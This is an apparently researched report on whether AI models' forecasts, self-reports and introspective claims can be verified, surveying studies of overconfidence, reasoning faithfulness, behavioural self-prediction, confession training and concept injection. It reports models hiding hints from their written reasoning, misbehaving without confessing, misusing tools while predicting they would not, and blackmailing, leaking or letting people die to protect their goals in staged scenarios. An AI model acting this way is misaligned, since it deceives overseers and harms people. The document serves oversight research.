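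Graders can also give high scores to reasoning that leads to a wrong answer. *TimeOmni-o1* (2026) describes a system that combines a language model with a model trained on numerical series. When GPT-5.4 graded the system's reasoning about existing series, the average score was 4.90 out of 5 for correct answers and 4.43 for wrong ones. Correct answers scored higher in all 12 subject areas, but anyone who relied on a high grade would have accepted many of the wrong answers.

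A certifier could test more directly whether grades predict accuracy by having one model answer each of several hundred settled questions many times. Comparing better-graded and worse-graded answers to the same question would control for difficulty. The test would need about 780 independent forecasts to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.1 between grades and accuracy. The closest evidence so far on real forecasting questions is the link that He and colleagues found between the Martingale Score and the Brier score, but the Martingale Score measures how beliefs change during reasoning, not the quality of the arguments.

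An explanation can also come from a part of the system that contributes nothing to the forecast's accuracy. Xu and colleagues cite a study of several systems that use language models to forecast numerical series. Removing the language model left the systems' accuracy unchanged or improved it.

### Changing the evidence

Reading an explanation shows which evidence a model mentions. To find out whether that evidence affects the forecast, the ministry can change the evidence and ask the model for a new forecast.

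The ministry can run a simple version of this test with the hiring survey described earlier, by telling one copy of the model that there was a sharp cut and another that there wasn't. It can also test whether the model counts the same evidence twice. A report of a sharp cut should multiply the odds of dislocations by six, which raises the forecast from 3% to 15.7%. If the model reads two newspaper articles about the same survey, the forecast should still be 15.7%. A model that treated the articles as independent evidence would multiply the odds by 36 and answer 53%.

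A remark unrelated to employment shouldn't change the forecast, but models may fail even this test, as the remark about a phone battery showed. Xu and colleagues also list sensitivity to small input changes among the negative findings about forecasting systems.

Repeating evidence is an especially useful test for models that search the web, where many pages repeat one original report. An explanation that cites five articles about the same survey may look better supported than one that cites only the survey, although the evidence is the same.

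As with coherence checks, a model can pass all these tests and still be wrong, in this case because the factor of six is mistaken. The ministry could check that factor against past downturns, which is easier than checking a forecast for 2040.

### Did the written reasoning produce the answer?

A model's chain of thought is faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer. Xu and colleagues note that coherent reasoning can be unfaithful, because a model can state a conclusion that its earlier steps don't support. They add that this is particularly hard to detect in forecasting, where the outcome is unknown when the model answers.

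One test is to edit the reasoning and see whether the answer changes to match. In the *TimeOmni-o1* experiments, the researchers replaced a statement about how high the values would be with five others, ranging from lowest to highest, and generated a new forecast for each. The forecasts moved in the direction of the edit 97.0% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The text clearly influenced this system's forecasts, but the test doesn't show that it included everything that influenced them. A forecast that follows its text this closely will also reflect mistakes in it.

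Researchers can also test whether a model's written reasoning leaves out something that influenced its answer. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions that included a hint about the answer. Among the cases in which the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in about 25% and DeepSeek R1 in about 39%. In the other cases, a reader would have seen an argument for the answer but no sign that the hint had prompted it.

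Those models are now old, but the reasoning of newer ones is not necessarily easier to monitor. In September 2026 OpenAI reported reduced monitorability in its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, meaning that an observer is less able to tell from the model's reasoning what it is doing. A certifier who has tested the faithfulness of one model's reasoning would therefore have to repeat the tests for the next model.

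Unfaithful reasoning causes different problems for the ministry and the company. The ministry can check an argument's facts and steps, so it can still use one that had nothing to do with how the model arrived at 3%. But that argument may support a different probability, such as 10%. The company wants to know what its model will do. If the model writes that it would keep the logs because auditors need them, the quality of that argument is irrelevant unless the same consideration would govern its behaviour on the server. The company can't establish this by reading the text, though experiments that look inside the network may help.

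### Records and proofs

A forecaster can prove some claims about a forecast, such as that it existed on a certain date. The usual method uses a hash function, which turns a document of any length into a short string of characters. Changing a single letter produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to find another document with the same string. The forecaster can send the string to an independent timestamping service and keep the document private. Once the document is published, anyone can recompute the string and check that it matches the timestamped one.

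If the document contained only the forecast, anyone could discover it before then by trying all 101 whole percentages from 0 to 100 and finding the one that matched. Adding a long random number to the document prevents this.

A page on Manifund, a website for funding charitable projects, describes a tool that does the same for tests of AI systems. Before a test, the system's developer records the metric, the data, the pass mark and other details in a file, and the tool timestamps the file's hash. This stops anyone from choosing the pass mark after seeing the score. The tool's creator says it proves only that the pass mark was set before the test, not that the result is correct. The tool doesn't yet have a standard way to link the file to evidence from the test run.

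The creator also read 29 published case studies from a Singapore programme for testing AI systems, and could work out what counted as a pass in only three of them. The creator is seeking money for the project and has an interest in finding such gaps, but the count is easy to check.

Timestamps don't prevent selective publication. Ten yes-or-no questions have 1,024 possible sets of answers. A forecaster could timestamp every set and later publish only the one that was entirely right. To prevent this, the ministry would need a public register of all of a forecaster's commitments, including those the forecaster never reveals, and a way to stop one forecaster from registering under many names.

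Proving that an answer is correct requires more. Noga Amit and co-authors have proposed self-proving models, which are trained to give an answer together with a proof that a separate verification program can check. The program is designed to almost never accept a wrong answer, whatever the model does, so the user has to trust only the program.

The greatest common divisor of two numbers is a simple example. Suppose a model says that the largest number dividing both 1,071 and 462 is 21. It can add that

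7 × 462 − 3 × 1,071 = 21.

A program first checks that 21 divides both 1,071 and 462. It then checks the equation, which shows that any number dividing both must also divide 21, so no common divisor is larger than 21. The program needs no information about how the model found the answer or how often it has been right before.

A forecast for 2040 usually has no proof of this kind, because today's facts don't determine what will happen, but parts of the forecast may have one. A program can check that a quoted figure appears in the official statistics, or that 15.7% follows from 3% and a factor of six, but not that the factor is right.

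Some self-reports are easier to prove than forecasts. If a coding agent says that all tests passed, the company can run them again. But rerunning a few sessions won't prove a model's statement that it would never delete logs, because the statement covers situations that nobody has listed. The company could instead take away the model's permission to delete logs and check the server's access rules. It may be able to prove that this small piece of software blocks deletion, and it would then no longer have to rely on the model's answer for those logs.

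## Can models predict their own performance and behaviour?

Blocking deletions on one server removes one reason to rely on the model's word. The company still has to decide which tasks to give the model and whether to believe its accounts of finished work. It can check many of these self-reports directly:

- For a stated chance of success on a task, it can have the model attempt the task.
- For a prediction of behaviour in a described situation, it can stage the situation many times and count what the model does.
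- For a report of a past action, it can read the log, provided that the log is complete.

Checking a model's claims about routine coding tasks against the outcomes often takes no more than an afternoon, so a company that has no record of the results has usually chosen not to collect one.

Predictions about rare, dangerous or distant outcomes are harder to check. By the rule of three, showing that a model deletes logs in fewer than one session in 10,000 takes about 30,000 sessions without a deletion. Giving a model control of a real power station to see whether it causes a blackout would be too dangerous. Checking a prediction about a six-month project means waiting six months for one outcome. Self-reports would be most useful in these cases, but nearly all the evidence about their accuracy comes from common, safe, quick tasks. Reports of internal states are even harder to check. *Don't Ask*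 (Martorell and Bianchi, 2026) found that models' ratings of such states were only weakly related to measurements made inside the network before the question was asked.

### Predicting success on a task

Early research on models' confidence used questions with short answers. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic had models estimate the probability that they knew the answer to a question. The models predicted fairly well which questions they would get right, but their probabilities were less well calibrated on unfamiliar kinds of question.

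An AI agent fixing a bug has to make many decisions in a row, and one mistake can ruin the result. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested three models on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of changes to existing software. A second copy of each model, which could read the code but not run it, estimated the chance that the first copy would succeed.

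| Model | Actual success | Average estimate after the work | AUROC before the work | AUROC after the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

The AUROC measures discrimination as the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect discrimination gives 1.

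All three models greatly overestimated their chances. Predicting 73% for every GPT-5.2-Codex task would give a Brier score of 0.38² + 0.35 × 0.65, or 0.37, much worse than the 0.25 from always predicting 50%. Across all models and methods, 62% of estimates for failed tasks were 70% or higher, while only 11% of estimates for successful tasks were below 30%.

The models' estimates separated successes from failures slightly better before the work than after it, although the models had less information beforehand. None of the differences was statistically significant, but Kaddour and colleagues suggest that seeing plausible finished code can make a model more confident. In one task, a model had to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser. Before the work, it gave a 45% chance of success, citing the risk that nobody would know the exact name of a setting. After seeing the code, it gave an 82%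 chance, but the code failed.

Comparing predictions from several models would not have exposed the problem. Before starting work, all three models gave predictions on the same side of 50% for 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of these shared predictions were right.

Telling the reviewing copy to look for bugs made its estimates more realistic. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the average gap between stated probabilities and success rates fell from 42 points to 30. But the estimates fell by about the same amount for successes and failures, so the instruction did not help the model distinguish between them. A statistical correction fitted to past results left a gap of only 1 point. However, with an AUROC of 0.58, most corrected estimates would be close to 35%, a figure the company could get from the success rate alone. For the other two models, estimates fell further on failed tasks. This may mean they became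 better at distinguishing failures from successes, but 100 tasks were too few to be sure.

Newer work still finds overconfidence. *Blind Spots* (October 2026) asked models to estimate their chance of success before they attempted tasks done by typing commands in a terminal. GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 points, and Qwen3.5-9B, a much smaller model, by 38. On a harder benchmark the gaps were 15 and 41 points. The models gave lower estimates on the harder tasks, but their success rates fell by more. A model calibrated on easy tasks may therefore still overestimate its chances on difficult ones.

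In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) had models from three families predict their success on 1,140 short coding tasks. Every model was overconfident, though most were better than chance at predicting which tasks they would solve. More capable Claude models were less overconfident than weaker ones, but the Llama and GPT families showed no such trend.

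Barkan and colleagues then offered models series of nine coding contracts. Each success earned a dollar and each failure lost one. The researchers chose contracts that the model had a 50% chance of completing. The models could decline any contract and could see their earlier results. Even after repeated failures, every model remained overconfident. GPT-4.1 barely changed how many contracts it accepted, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept only about half, and its profit rose. Declining contracts at random would not have raised its profit, because half of the accepted contracts would still have failed. Sonnet must therefore have declined the contracts it was more likely to fail. This discrimination had been of little use while it accepted too many contracts.

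How estimates change during a task is less clear. Barkan and colleagues asked agents for a new estimate after each step of longer coding tasks, and the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. In Kaddour and colleagues' experiment, Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, which was below its actual success rate of 27%. The two experiments used different models, tasks and questions. In Kaddour and colleagues' experiment, the estimates came from a separate copy of the model that had been told to look for signs of confusion. These estimates fell in both successful and failed attempts, so a company that stopped work whenever confidence dropped would have abandoned many attempts that would have succeeded.

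Training on outcomes can help models predict their own performance. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, to state its chance of completing a task at every step. Part of the model's reward was 1 minus the squared error of that probability, so reporting its actual estimate maximised that part of its expected reward.

Training the model on recorded attempts raised its AUROC from 0.46–0.58 to 0.68–0.85 across three simulated environments. In two of the three, a simple predictor that used only the step number and output length did better than the trained model. But after Hathidara removed what those two quantities could explain, the trained model's AUROC was still 0.63–0.81, compared with about 0.5 for the untrained model, so training had taught it something beyond those two quantities.

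In a further test, the model trained on its own live attempts, and the average gap between its confidence and its success rate fell from 42 points to below 12. It mainly learned to recognise which tasks it would fail, and had more difficulty telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. The company could therefore rely on such estimates more when deciding which tasks to assign than when deciding when to interrupt one. The method also requires many tasks with known outcomes, so the company cannot apply it directly to the rare or distant cases.

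### Predicting behaviour

When the company asks whether its model would delete logs, it wants to know what the model is inclined to do rather than what it can do. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, September 2026) tested predictions of this kind using nine sets of tests, covering lying under pressure, discrimination, misuse of tools and other behaviour. It tested six small or medium-sized models and three leading ones, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each run with and without reasoning.

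In one set, a model answers a question correctly, and the user then insists that another answer is right. The researchers measured how often the model gave in for each academic subject in the test, and the model had to predict these rates. Its score was the correlation between predicted and measured rates across subjects, so a model that predicted the same rate for every subject scored zero, even if that rate matched the measured average.

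The table shows average correlations with a model's actual behaviour over all nine sets.

| Information given | The model's answers about itself | The model's answers about capable AI agents in general | Other models' answers about themselves, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| The exact test items | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.35 |

When models had only a description, their answers about themselves had almost no predictive value. Seeing the exact items helped, but the models did no better when asked about themselves than when asked about AI agents in general. Giving a model its own record also helped, raising the correlation to 0.19, but Claude Sonnet 4 reached 0.28 when it read the same records while acting as an outside analyst. The best predictor was the average of other models' measured rates, which had a correlation of 0.53 with the model's behaviour.

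The comparison between 0.35 and 0.24 somewhat favours the other models, because averaging several answers cancels some of their separate errors. Blandfort and Pawar's measure of self-advantage avoids this problem by comparing each model's answers with its own behaviour and with every other model's. If one model gives in most often on law questions and another on chemistry questions, the predictions of a model with self-knowledge should match its own rates more closely than the other's. On average, answers correlated at 0.27 with the answering model's own behaviour and at 0.25 with other models' behaviour, a self-advantage of only 0.02. (The 0.27 differs slightly from the 0.24 in the table because this calculation leaves out constant answers.)

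A small self-advantage would mean little if all the models behaved alike. They nearly did on a test of knowledge, where only about 4% of the reliably measured variation was specific to a model. The figure was about 97% when the models acted as airline agents whose customers pressed them to break company policy, so a model could have known much more about itself. The airline tests were also hard to predict because the models saw only the start of a long conversation.

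The study does not rule out self-knowledge. After accounting for how other models behaved, predictions based on the exact items still had a correlation of 0.12 with a model's behaviour, although general skill at reading the items could also explain this. The leading models did not predict themselves significantly better than the smaller ones, but the difference of 0.02 had a 95% interval from −0.12 to 0.17, so a moderate advantage remains possible.

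Naming the model consistently shifted its predictions in what Blandfort and Pawar call the flattering direction. On the six sets of tests in which a high rate is harmful, models predicted lower rates for themselves than for AI agents in general. The difference was 15 percentage points when they were given a description and 9 points when they were given the exact items. On the knowledge test, where a high score is good, they predicted higher scores for themselves.

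This shift is the difference between two answers, and the more flattering answer is sometimes the more accurate one. In a test of cheating for points, the models' average prediction for themselves was 2 points too low, while their prediction for AI agents in general was 31 points too high. Over all nine sets, asking about AI agents in general reduced the average understatement from 19 points to 7. But the typical error, ignoring its direction, was 27 points when models were asked about AI agents in general and 25 when they were asked about themselves. A company that switched to the general question would get falsely reassuring estimates less often, but its estimates would be no more accurate overall.

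The tests of tool misuse under pressure come closest to the company's question. When given descriptions of the situations, every model answered that it would not misuse the tools in any of them. In the final test, GPT-5.5 never misused them, but several other models often did. Since safe and unsafe models gave the same answer, the answer was no evidence of which kind a model was. If the company's model answers that it would not delete logs, the company should be about as confident that it won't as it was before asking.

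### Staged situations

Earlier sections recommended staging the situation instead, but Blandfort and Pawar's results show that a staged test can easily fail to predict how a model behaves in the real one. They had GPT-5.5 write imitation scenarios from a description of each test, then observed what the models did in them. The average correlation with the models' behaviour in the real tests was only 0.14.

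It did much better, with a correlation of 0.56, on scenarios in which an agent could protect its goals by blackmailing someone, leaking secrets or letting a person die. Models shown these scenarios in full still predicted almost no misconduct, although the measured rate reached 85% in some versions. When GPT-5.5 could copy the original scenarios, the correlation fell to 0.27. Its copies had the right format, with an inbox full of emails, but rarely recreated the pressure that led to misconduct. The company should therefore make sure its staged sessions give the model a real reason to delete the logs, because without one, even an exact replica of the server could make the model look safer than it is.

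### One response or many situations

*Looking Inward* (2024), by Felix Binder and colleagues, seems to contradict these findings. They trained a model to predict features of its own response to a single prompt, such as the second word. They also trained a different model on records of the first model's behaviour. The first model predicted its own responses better than the second model predicted them, and the paper concludes that the first model had privileged access to information about itself. *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models* (Geiping, 2026) cites this result alongside a later study that found no such access when models answered questions about their understanding of language.

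Blandfort and Pawar repeated this kind of training with four models. On new prompts, Llama 3.3's accuracy at predicting features of its own responses rose from 45.8% to 73.6%, and Qwen3-30B's rose from 34.2% to 70.2%. Always choosing the most common answer would have scored about 43%. But the training hardly changed how well the models described their general behaviour. The correlation between self-reports and behaviour rose from 0.18 to 0.19 for Llama and from 0.13 to 0.20 for Qwen.

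Both results can be right because they concern different predictions. While a network processes a prompt, it computes much of what determines its next response, and training could enable it to report some of this. Its weights determine how often it gives in to users across hundreds of conversations, but it may not compute that rate while answering a question. Blandfort and Pawar offer this explanation as a hypothesis they have not tested.

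The two studies also used different comparisons. Binder and colleagues compared the model with one outsider that had learned from a limited set of records, so a better-informed outsider might close the gap. Blandfort and Pawar compared the model with what many other models said and did.

If the hypothesis is correct, the company would learn more by giving the model 200 concrete situations than by asking it one general question. But the most direct way to do this is to have the model respond in full to each one, and the company would then observe the model's behaviour and not need the self-report.

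Another drawback of training a model on its own measured rates is that the training can change its behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar measured how much more often models agreed with a statement about their behaviour when agreeing meant answering "yes" than when it meant answering "no". They then trained the models to predict rates of this kind. The predictions improved, but the difference itself moved by an average of 27 points in Llama and 5 points in Gemma, another open-weight model. A model trained this way may partly describe how it behaved before the training, so the company would have to measure its behaviour again afterwards.

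### Reports of past actions

An agent may falsely report that it finished a job because it didn't check carefully enough, without intending to mislead. In one of Kaddour and colleagues' tasks, a one-line change meant to add a missing identifier to search results failed. A reviewing model had given the change an 85% chance of being correct. A copy of the model with instructions to find problems gave it 25%, having noticed that a later step would drop the identifier.

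OpenAI's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (December 2025) describes a way to train models to report their own misconduct. After giving its answer, the model writes a confession saying whether it followed its instructions. A grader rewards the confession only for honesty, and the confession does not affect the reward for the answer, so the model loses no reward by admitting that it broke a rule. OpenAI tested a version of GPT-5 Thinking in situations designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model misbehaved without confessing in 4.4% of cases.

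That figure is a share of all cases, including those in which the model behaved well. If the model misbehaved in half of the cases, it failed to confess about 9% of its misconduct, and if it misbehaved in a fifth, it failed to confess 22%. The company needs to know the share of misconduct that the model fails to confess, together with the rate of false confessions.

Suppose the company's model deletes logs in 1% of sessions, confesses to 80% of the deletions, and falsely confesses in 2% of the other sessions. In 10,000 sessions, it would delete logs in 100, confess to 80 of those deletions, and make 198 false confessions. The company could find most of the deletions by checking the 278 sessions with confessions. The other 9,722 sessions would contain the remaining 20 deletions, a rate of about 0.2%. A session without a confession is therefore less likely than average to contain a deletion,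 but the company could not treat the lack of a confession as proof that the model behaved well.

Measuring how many deletions the model fails to confess would take a lot of checking on real work, because a random check of 500 sessions without confessions would find only about one deletion. Staged sessions would produce more deletions, but the model might confess more readily in them than on the real server.

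The training also depends on the grader recognising false confessions. If the model deletes a log and denies it, and the grader doesn't notice, the training rewards the denial. The company can reduce this risk by keeping a copy of the logs where the model cannot reach it, during training and afterwards.

### A laboratory measure rated by its own models

Self-assessments already inform public claims about AI progress. Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI Builds Itself* argues that public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that measuring this requires direct evidence from inside AI companies. In September, Anthropic published its R&D Automation Index. By this measure, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic notes that its own models made the ratings.

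Models tend to overrate their chances of success, which gives some reason to suspect that such ratings also run high. In Kaddour and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.2-Codex also rated its own code 23 points higher than other models' code. But Gemini 3 Pro preferred GPT's code to its own by 19 points, so models do not always favour themselves. None of these experiments tested judgements about who had led a project.

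Errors in the ratings could change the headline figure a good deal. Suppose the raters miss 10% of the work that Claude really led and wrongly credit Claude with leading 10% of the rest. If Claude led a share s of the work, the published figure would be

0.9s + 0.1(1 − s),

which equals 26% when s is 20%. If the raters wrongly credited Claude with 20% of the rest, s would be only about 9%.

A constant rate of false credit can't explain the increase, because the published figure for February was below 1%. If raters had wrongly credited Claude with 10% of other people's work, that figure would have been about 10% or more, even if Claude had led nothing. The rate of false credit in February must therefore have been about 1% or less. The increase could still be due to a rise in that rate by August. For example, a newer model might have made the August ratings, or Claude might have written more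 of the plans and reports by then, so that the raters saw fewer traces of the decisions people made.

Anthropic could test for a growing error by having the same model rate the work from both months. It could also hide which work Claude did, or have another company's models repeat the ratings. Most importantly, researchers who had not seen the ratings could judge a random sample of the work. With 400 items, the 95% margin of error around a share of 26% would be about 4 percentage points. The sample should include items that the models said Claude had not led, because otherwise the check would not reveal missed cases. At least two people should judge each item, since they could disagree about what leading means.

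A harder test would check whether the ratings predict anything. Chan, in *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, proposes that developers predict the results of tests before running them, and that a judge then compare the predictions with the results. He suggests a control group that knows only basic facts about the model, so that a developer gets no credit for predictions that anyone could have made.

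For the index, Anthropic could choose projects at random and have their human supervisors step back for a week, with someone else watching only for safety problems. Beforehand, it would record the slowdown it expected for each project based on its rating, and outsiders would make their own predictions from a short description. If projects rated as led by Claude slowed down as much as the others, the ratings would be measuring something other than who leads the work.

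## Can a model's report of its internal state be checked?

Suppose the company's model finishes a job and reports that it considered deleting the logs but kept them because auditors need them. The server's records show that it deleted nothing, but they would look the same if the model had never considered deletion or had held back for another reason. The report describes a computation that ended when the model gave its answer, so no later event will show whether the report was true. The model's written reasoning may not show this either, since it can leave out what influenced the answer.

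Engineers can check some of a model's reports about its internal state against a record of its computation. Many current models contain groups of small networks, called experts, and send each word through only a few of them. Geiping trained models to report which expert ranked highest for a given word, and they learned to do this better than chance, even with 256 experts in a layer. They also learned to report some of the probabilities they had given to possible next words. But nobody knows which numbers in a network would show that a model is considering deleting something, so a report of that can't be checked this way.

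In 2023 Ethan Perez and Robert Long proposed training models on self-reports that people can check, hoping that other self-reports would improve too. Geiping's training made little difference to the models' results on tests of honesty and truthfulness, so those results show no sign of this wider benefit.

### Four criteria for a report

An accurate report can be useless as evidence. If a model's training data contains thousands of statements that it doesn't delete logs, for the auditors' sake, the model will probably repeat this when asked. The statement may be true, but the model might keep making it even if later training changed how it treats logs.

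Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, sets four criteria for a report that shows awareness of an internal state:

- Accuracy requires the description to be correct. A model fails if it claims knowledge it doesn't have or misdescribes how it did a calculation.
- Grounding requires the description to depend causally on the state, so that a different state would have led to a different description. A model that calls itself "a transformer-based language model" is right, but it may say so only because its training taught it to.
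- Internality requires the causal path to stay inside the network. A model fails if it notices that it is obsessed with a subject only by reading several sentences of its own output.
- Metacognitive representation requires the model to register a fact about its state before or while describing it. Suppose researchers stimulate neurons that push a model to say "love". Asked what it is thinking about, it begins "I am thinking about" and the push supplies the last word. The sentence is true, but the model had not recognised anything about its state before finishing it.

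Lindsey, who works at Anthropic, offers only indirect evidence that models meet the last criterion. His main experiment tests grounding.

### Injecting a concept

To find out whether a report depends on an internal state, researchers need to know what the state is. Lindsey solves this by creating it. As a model processes text, each layer of the network produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for each word or part of a word. The experiment works as follows:

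1. Ask the model to "Tell me about bread" and record the activations at one layer just before it answers.
2. Subtract the average activations for the same request about other words. The difference represents the concept of bread.
3. In a new session, tell the model that researchers can inject "thoughts" into its network. Ask whether it detects one and, if so, what it is about.
4. On some trials, multiply the bread numbers by a chosen strength and add them to the activations at that layer, from just before the question until the end of the answer. On control trials, add nothing.
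5. Count a detection if the model coherently reports an injected thought, does so before mentioning bread, and names the concept correctly. Count a false alarm if it reports a thought on a control trial.

Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models in the study, succeeded on about 20% of trials at the layer and injection strength that worked best. None of the released Claude models gave a false alarm in 100 control trials, which by the rule of three is compatible with a true rate of up to 3%. The injections did not make Opus 4.1 answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions, so a general tendency to agree doesn't explain the result. In one of the odder failures, a response after an injection of "ocean" denied any injected thought and added that the ocean remained calm.

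Suppose a model detects 20% of injections and gives false alarms on 3% of other trials, and half of all trials contain an injection. A "yes" would raise the chance of an injection from 50% to 87%, but a "no" would lower it only to 45%. The company mostly hopes to hear denials, but at these rates a denial would be very weak evidence that there was no injection.

Explaining the experiment in the instructions also helped. When Lindsey instead asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, it said yes in 42% of trials with an injection and 20% without one, but only 2 of 50 answers gave any sign that it had recognised the injected concept.

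Lindsey also tested Opus 4.1's reports of its intentions. He inserted the word "bread" into a conversation as if the model had said it, where it made no sense. In its next turn, the model described the word as an accident. But when he also injected the concept of bread into the activations preceding the word, the model described it as intended. Its account therefore depended on its earlier activations, as grounding requires, but it was false because Lindsey had written the word.

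### How a change becomes a report

In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of a network that produce such reports. They showed three open-weight models a text with ten labelled words and injected a concept at one of the words or nowhere. Each model had to give the label of the affected word or answer "none". The researchers scored only the first piece of the answer, so the model could not draw on text it had already written. The table gives averages over six ways of labelling the words.

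| Model | Right word after an injection | "None" without an injection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54% | 89% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44% | 63% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 66% | 88% |

Guessing at random among the ten words would be right 10% of the time. The results are somewhat inflated because Zou and colleagues kept only the 300 concepts that had worked best in a preliminary test. The results also depended heavily on the labels. When the labels were digits in random order, Llama reported a change in 87% of the trials that had none.

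The researchers then examined attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another. They copied a head's output from a run without an injection into a run with one, or the reverse, and checked whether the answer changed. In each model, they found sets of 32 "gate heads", 3–4% of the total, that influence whether the model reports a change. One or two "router heads" in a later layer help determine which word it names.

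Resetting the gate heads suppressed many reports, even when the router heads still carried the location. Another test combined the gate heads' outputs from an injection at one word with the router heads' outputs from an injection at another. The models named the router heads' word in about 38–40% of trials and the gate heads' word in 3–5%.

This is good evidence of grounding, because changing particular components predictably changed the report. It also helps explain why models miss some injections. Concepts that the models located well and concepts they located badly caused changes of similar size, but the gate heads picked up the changes from the well-located concepts better. A model can therefore answer "none" after a change nearly as large as one it would report. However, all three models are small, and a network in normal use does not have concepts added from outside.

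### Noticing that something is wrong

In Lindsey's experiment, a model could correctly report an injection by reacting to anything unusual, since an injection is itself unusual. To test for this, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, added trials in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept but left its activations unchanged. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B, which had both reproduced Lindsey's basic result, often reported injections in these trials too.

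The researchers then asked the models to choose whether the prompt had been altered, the activations had been altered, or there had been no intervention. Llama performed near chance, and Qwen mostly answered that there had been no intervention. Singh and colleagues conclude that success in the original experiment doesn't establish introspection, though they don't claim that models are incapable of it. Zou and colleagues reply that noticing an internal anomaly is introspection if the report is grounded, internal and not a direct translation of the anomaly into words. The two groups disagree partly about how to define introspection. Under either definition, the company would have a practical problem, because strange prompts and altered activations can both set off the alarm, and the company couldn't tell from the alarm which had occurred.

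In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) found that models often detect that a concept has been injected without correctly identifying it. They injected 821 concepts into Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At the best layers, the models detected 54% and 32% of injections, respectively, but they never correctly identified more than 14% and 13%. Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses, 75% were "apple".

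Even the correct guesses may depend little on introspection. When Lederman and Mahowald stopped the injection at the end of the prompt, Qwen detected about as many injections as before, but at later layers it mentioned the right concept much less often. Correct guesses also tended to appear later in an answer than wrong ones. This would be expected if the model first noticed an anomaly, and the continuing injection then made it more likely to talk about the concept.

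Injections also made Qwen agree with some absurd claims. At one setting, it reported in 29% of trials that it felt as though it had hands, and in 16% it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. These rates were lower than its detection rate at the same setting, so a readiness to say yes does not explain all the detections.

The models in Zou and colleagues' study could often name the affected word, so a report can contain more than the fact that something happened. The company would find it useful to learn that something odd occurred while its model was reading a particular file, but that would not show whether the model had considered deleting the logs.

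In other experiments, researchers ask models to predict labels calculated from the models' own activations. Ji-An and colleagues showed a model labeled sentences about everyday actions, and it learned to label new ones. Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the words alone, before any layer of the network had processed them, and these did at least as well as the model. When they constructed labels unrelated to the sentences' meaning, the model's accuracy fell close to what it would have achieved by always giving the more common label. Its original success therefore doesn't show that it had access to its activations.

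*Looking Inward*, described earlier, used a stronger comparison to argue for privileged access. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) also reports that leading models have privileged access to how they choose their answers, but this ability did not transfer easily between tasks or models.

### Ratings and the effect of asking

Asking about an internal state can also change it. Martorell and Bianchi had eight models rate how happy, interested, focused or impulsive they were from 0 to 9. For comparison, they also estimated each state from the model's activations, using a formula called a probe. They fitted the happiness probe, for example, to the difference between a model's activations when it played a happy character and when it played a sad one.

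The rating question typically moved the probe's reading 3.1 standard deviations from its value when the conversation continued normally. A question about the length of the previous answer moved it just as far. Among the cases with a clear positive relationship between ratings and readings, readings taken before the question explained 2% of the variation in ratings, compared with 14% for readings taken after it.

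When the researchers pushed a model's activations towards happiness or another state, its rating of that state changed in the expected direction in 25 of the 32 combinations of model and state. But the rating was more closely related to the probe for its own state than to the other three probes in only 9 of the 32, and about 8 would be expected by chance. A more sensitive comparison did find a slight preference for the right probe. A rating can therefore depend on a model's internal states and still be a poor measure of the particular state being rated.

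The largest model in the study had 27 billion parameters, and the ratings were not better measures in larger models. Martorell and Bianchi also acknowledge that the probes may detect the mood of the text rather than a separate state of the model.

### A test that does not read the report

*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) comes closest to certifying a self-report from process-level evidence alone. The researchers trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to make choices for 100 fictional characters, such as which washing machine Gregor Samsa would buy. Each character had random weights for five attributes, such as noise and price, so the model could not work out the weights from common sense. In training, the model saw only which of two products a character preferred, not the weights. In separate sessions, the researchers asked it to state the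 weights it was using, then compared its answers with the weights its choices implied.

After 1,000 training steps, the weights implied by the model's choices had a correlation of 0.82 with the true weights, but only about 0.25 with the weights it stated. After 3,000 steps, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to describe its preferences. Atkinson and colleagues had two versions of the model that chose well, but only the later one described its choices accurately.

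They attached small sets of extra weights, called adapters, to each version and trained each adapter on a single new character. They kept 32 matched pairs in which the later version's adapter gave accurate reports and the earlier version's did not. For every adapter, they estimated how much each part contributed to the choices and to the self-report. They then calculated how similar the two patterns were, with 1 for identical patterns and 0 for unrelated ones. High similarity suggests that the report and the behaviour have a common cause. The test is blinded in that the score doesn't depend on whether the report is correct, and it could be calculated for a report in a language nobody understood.

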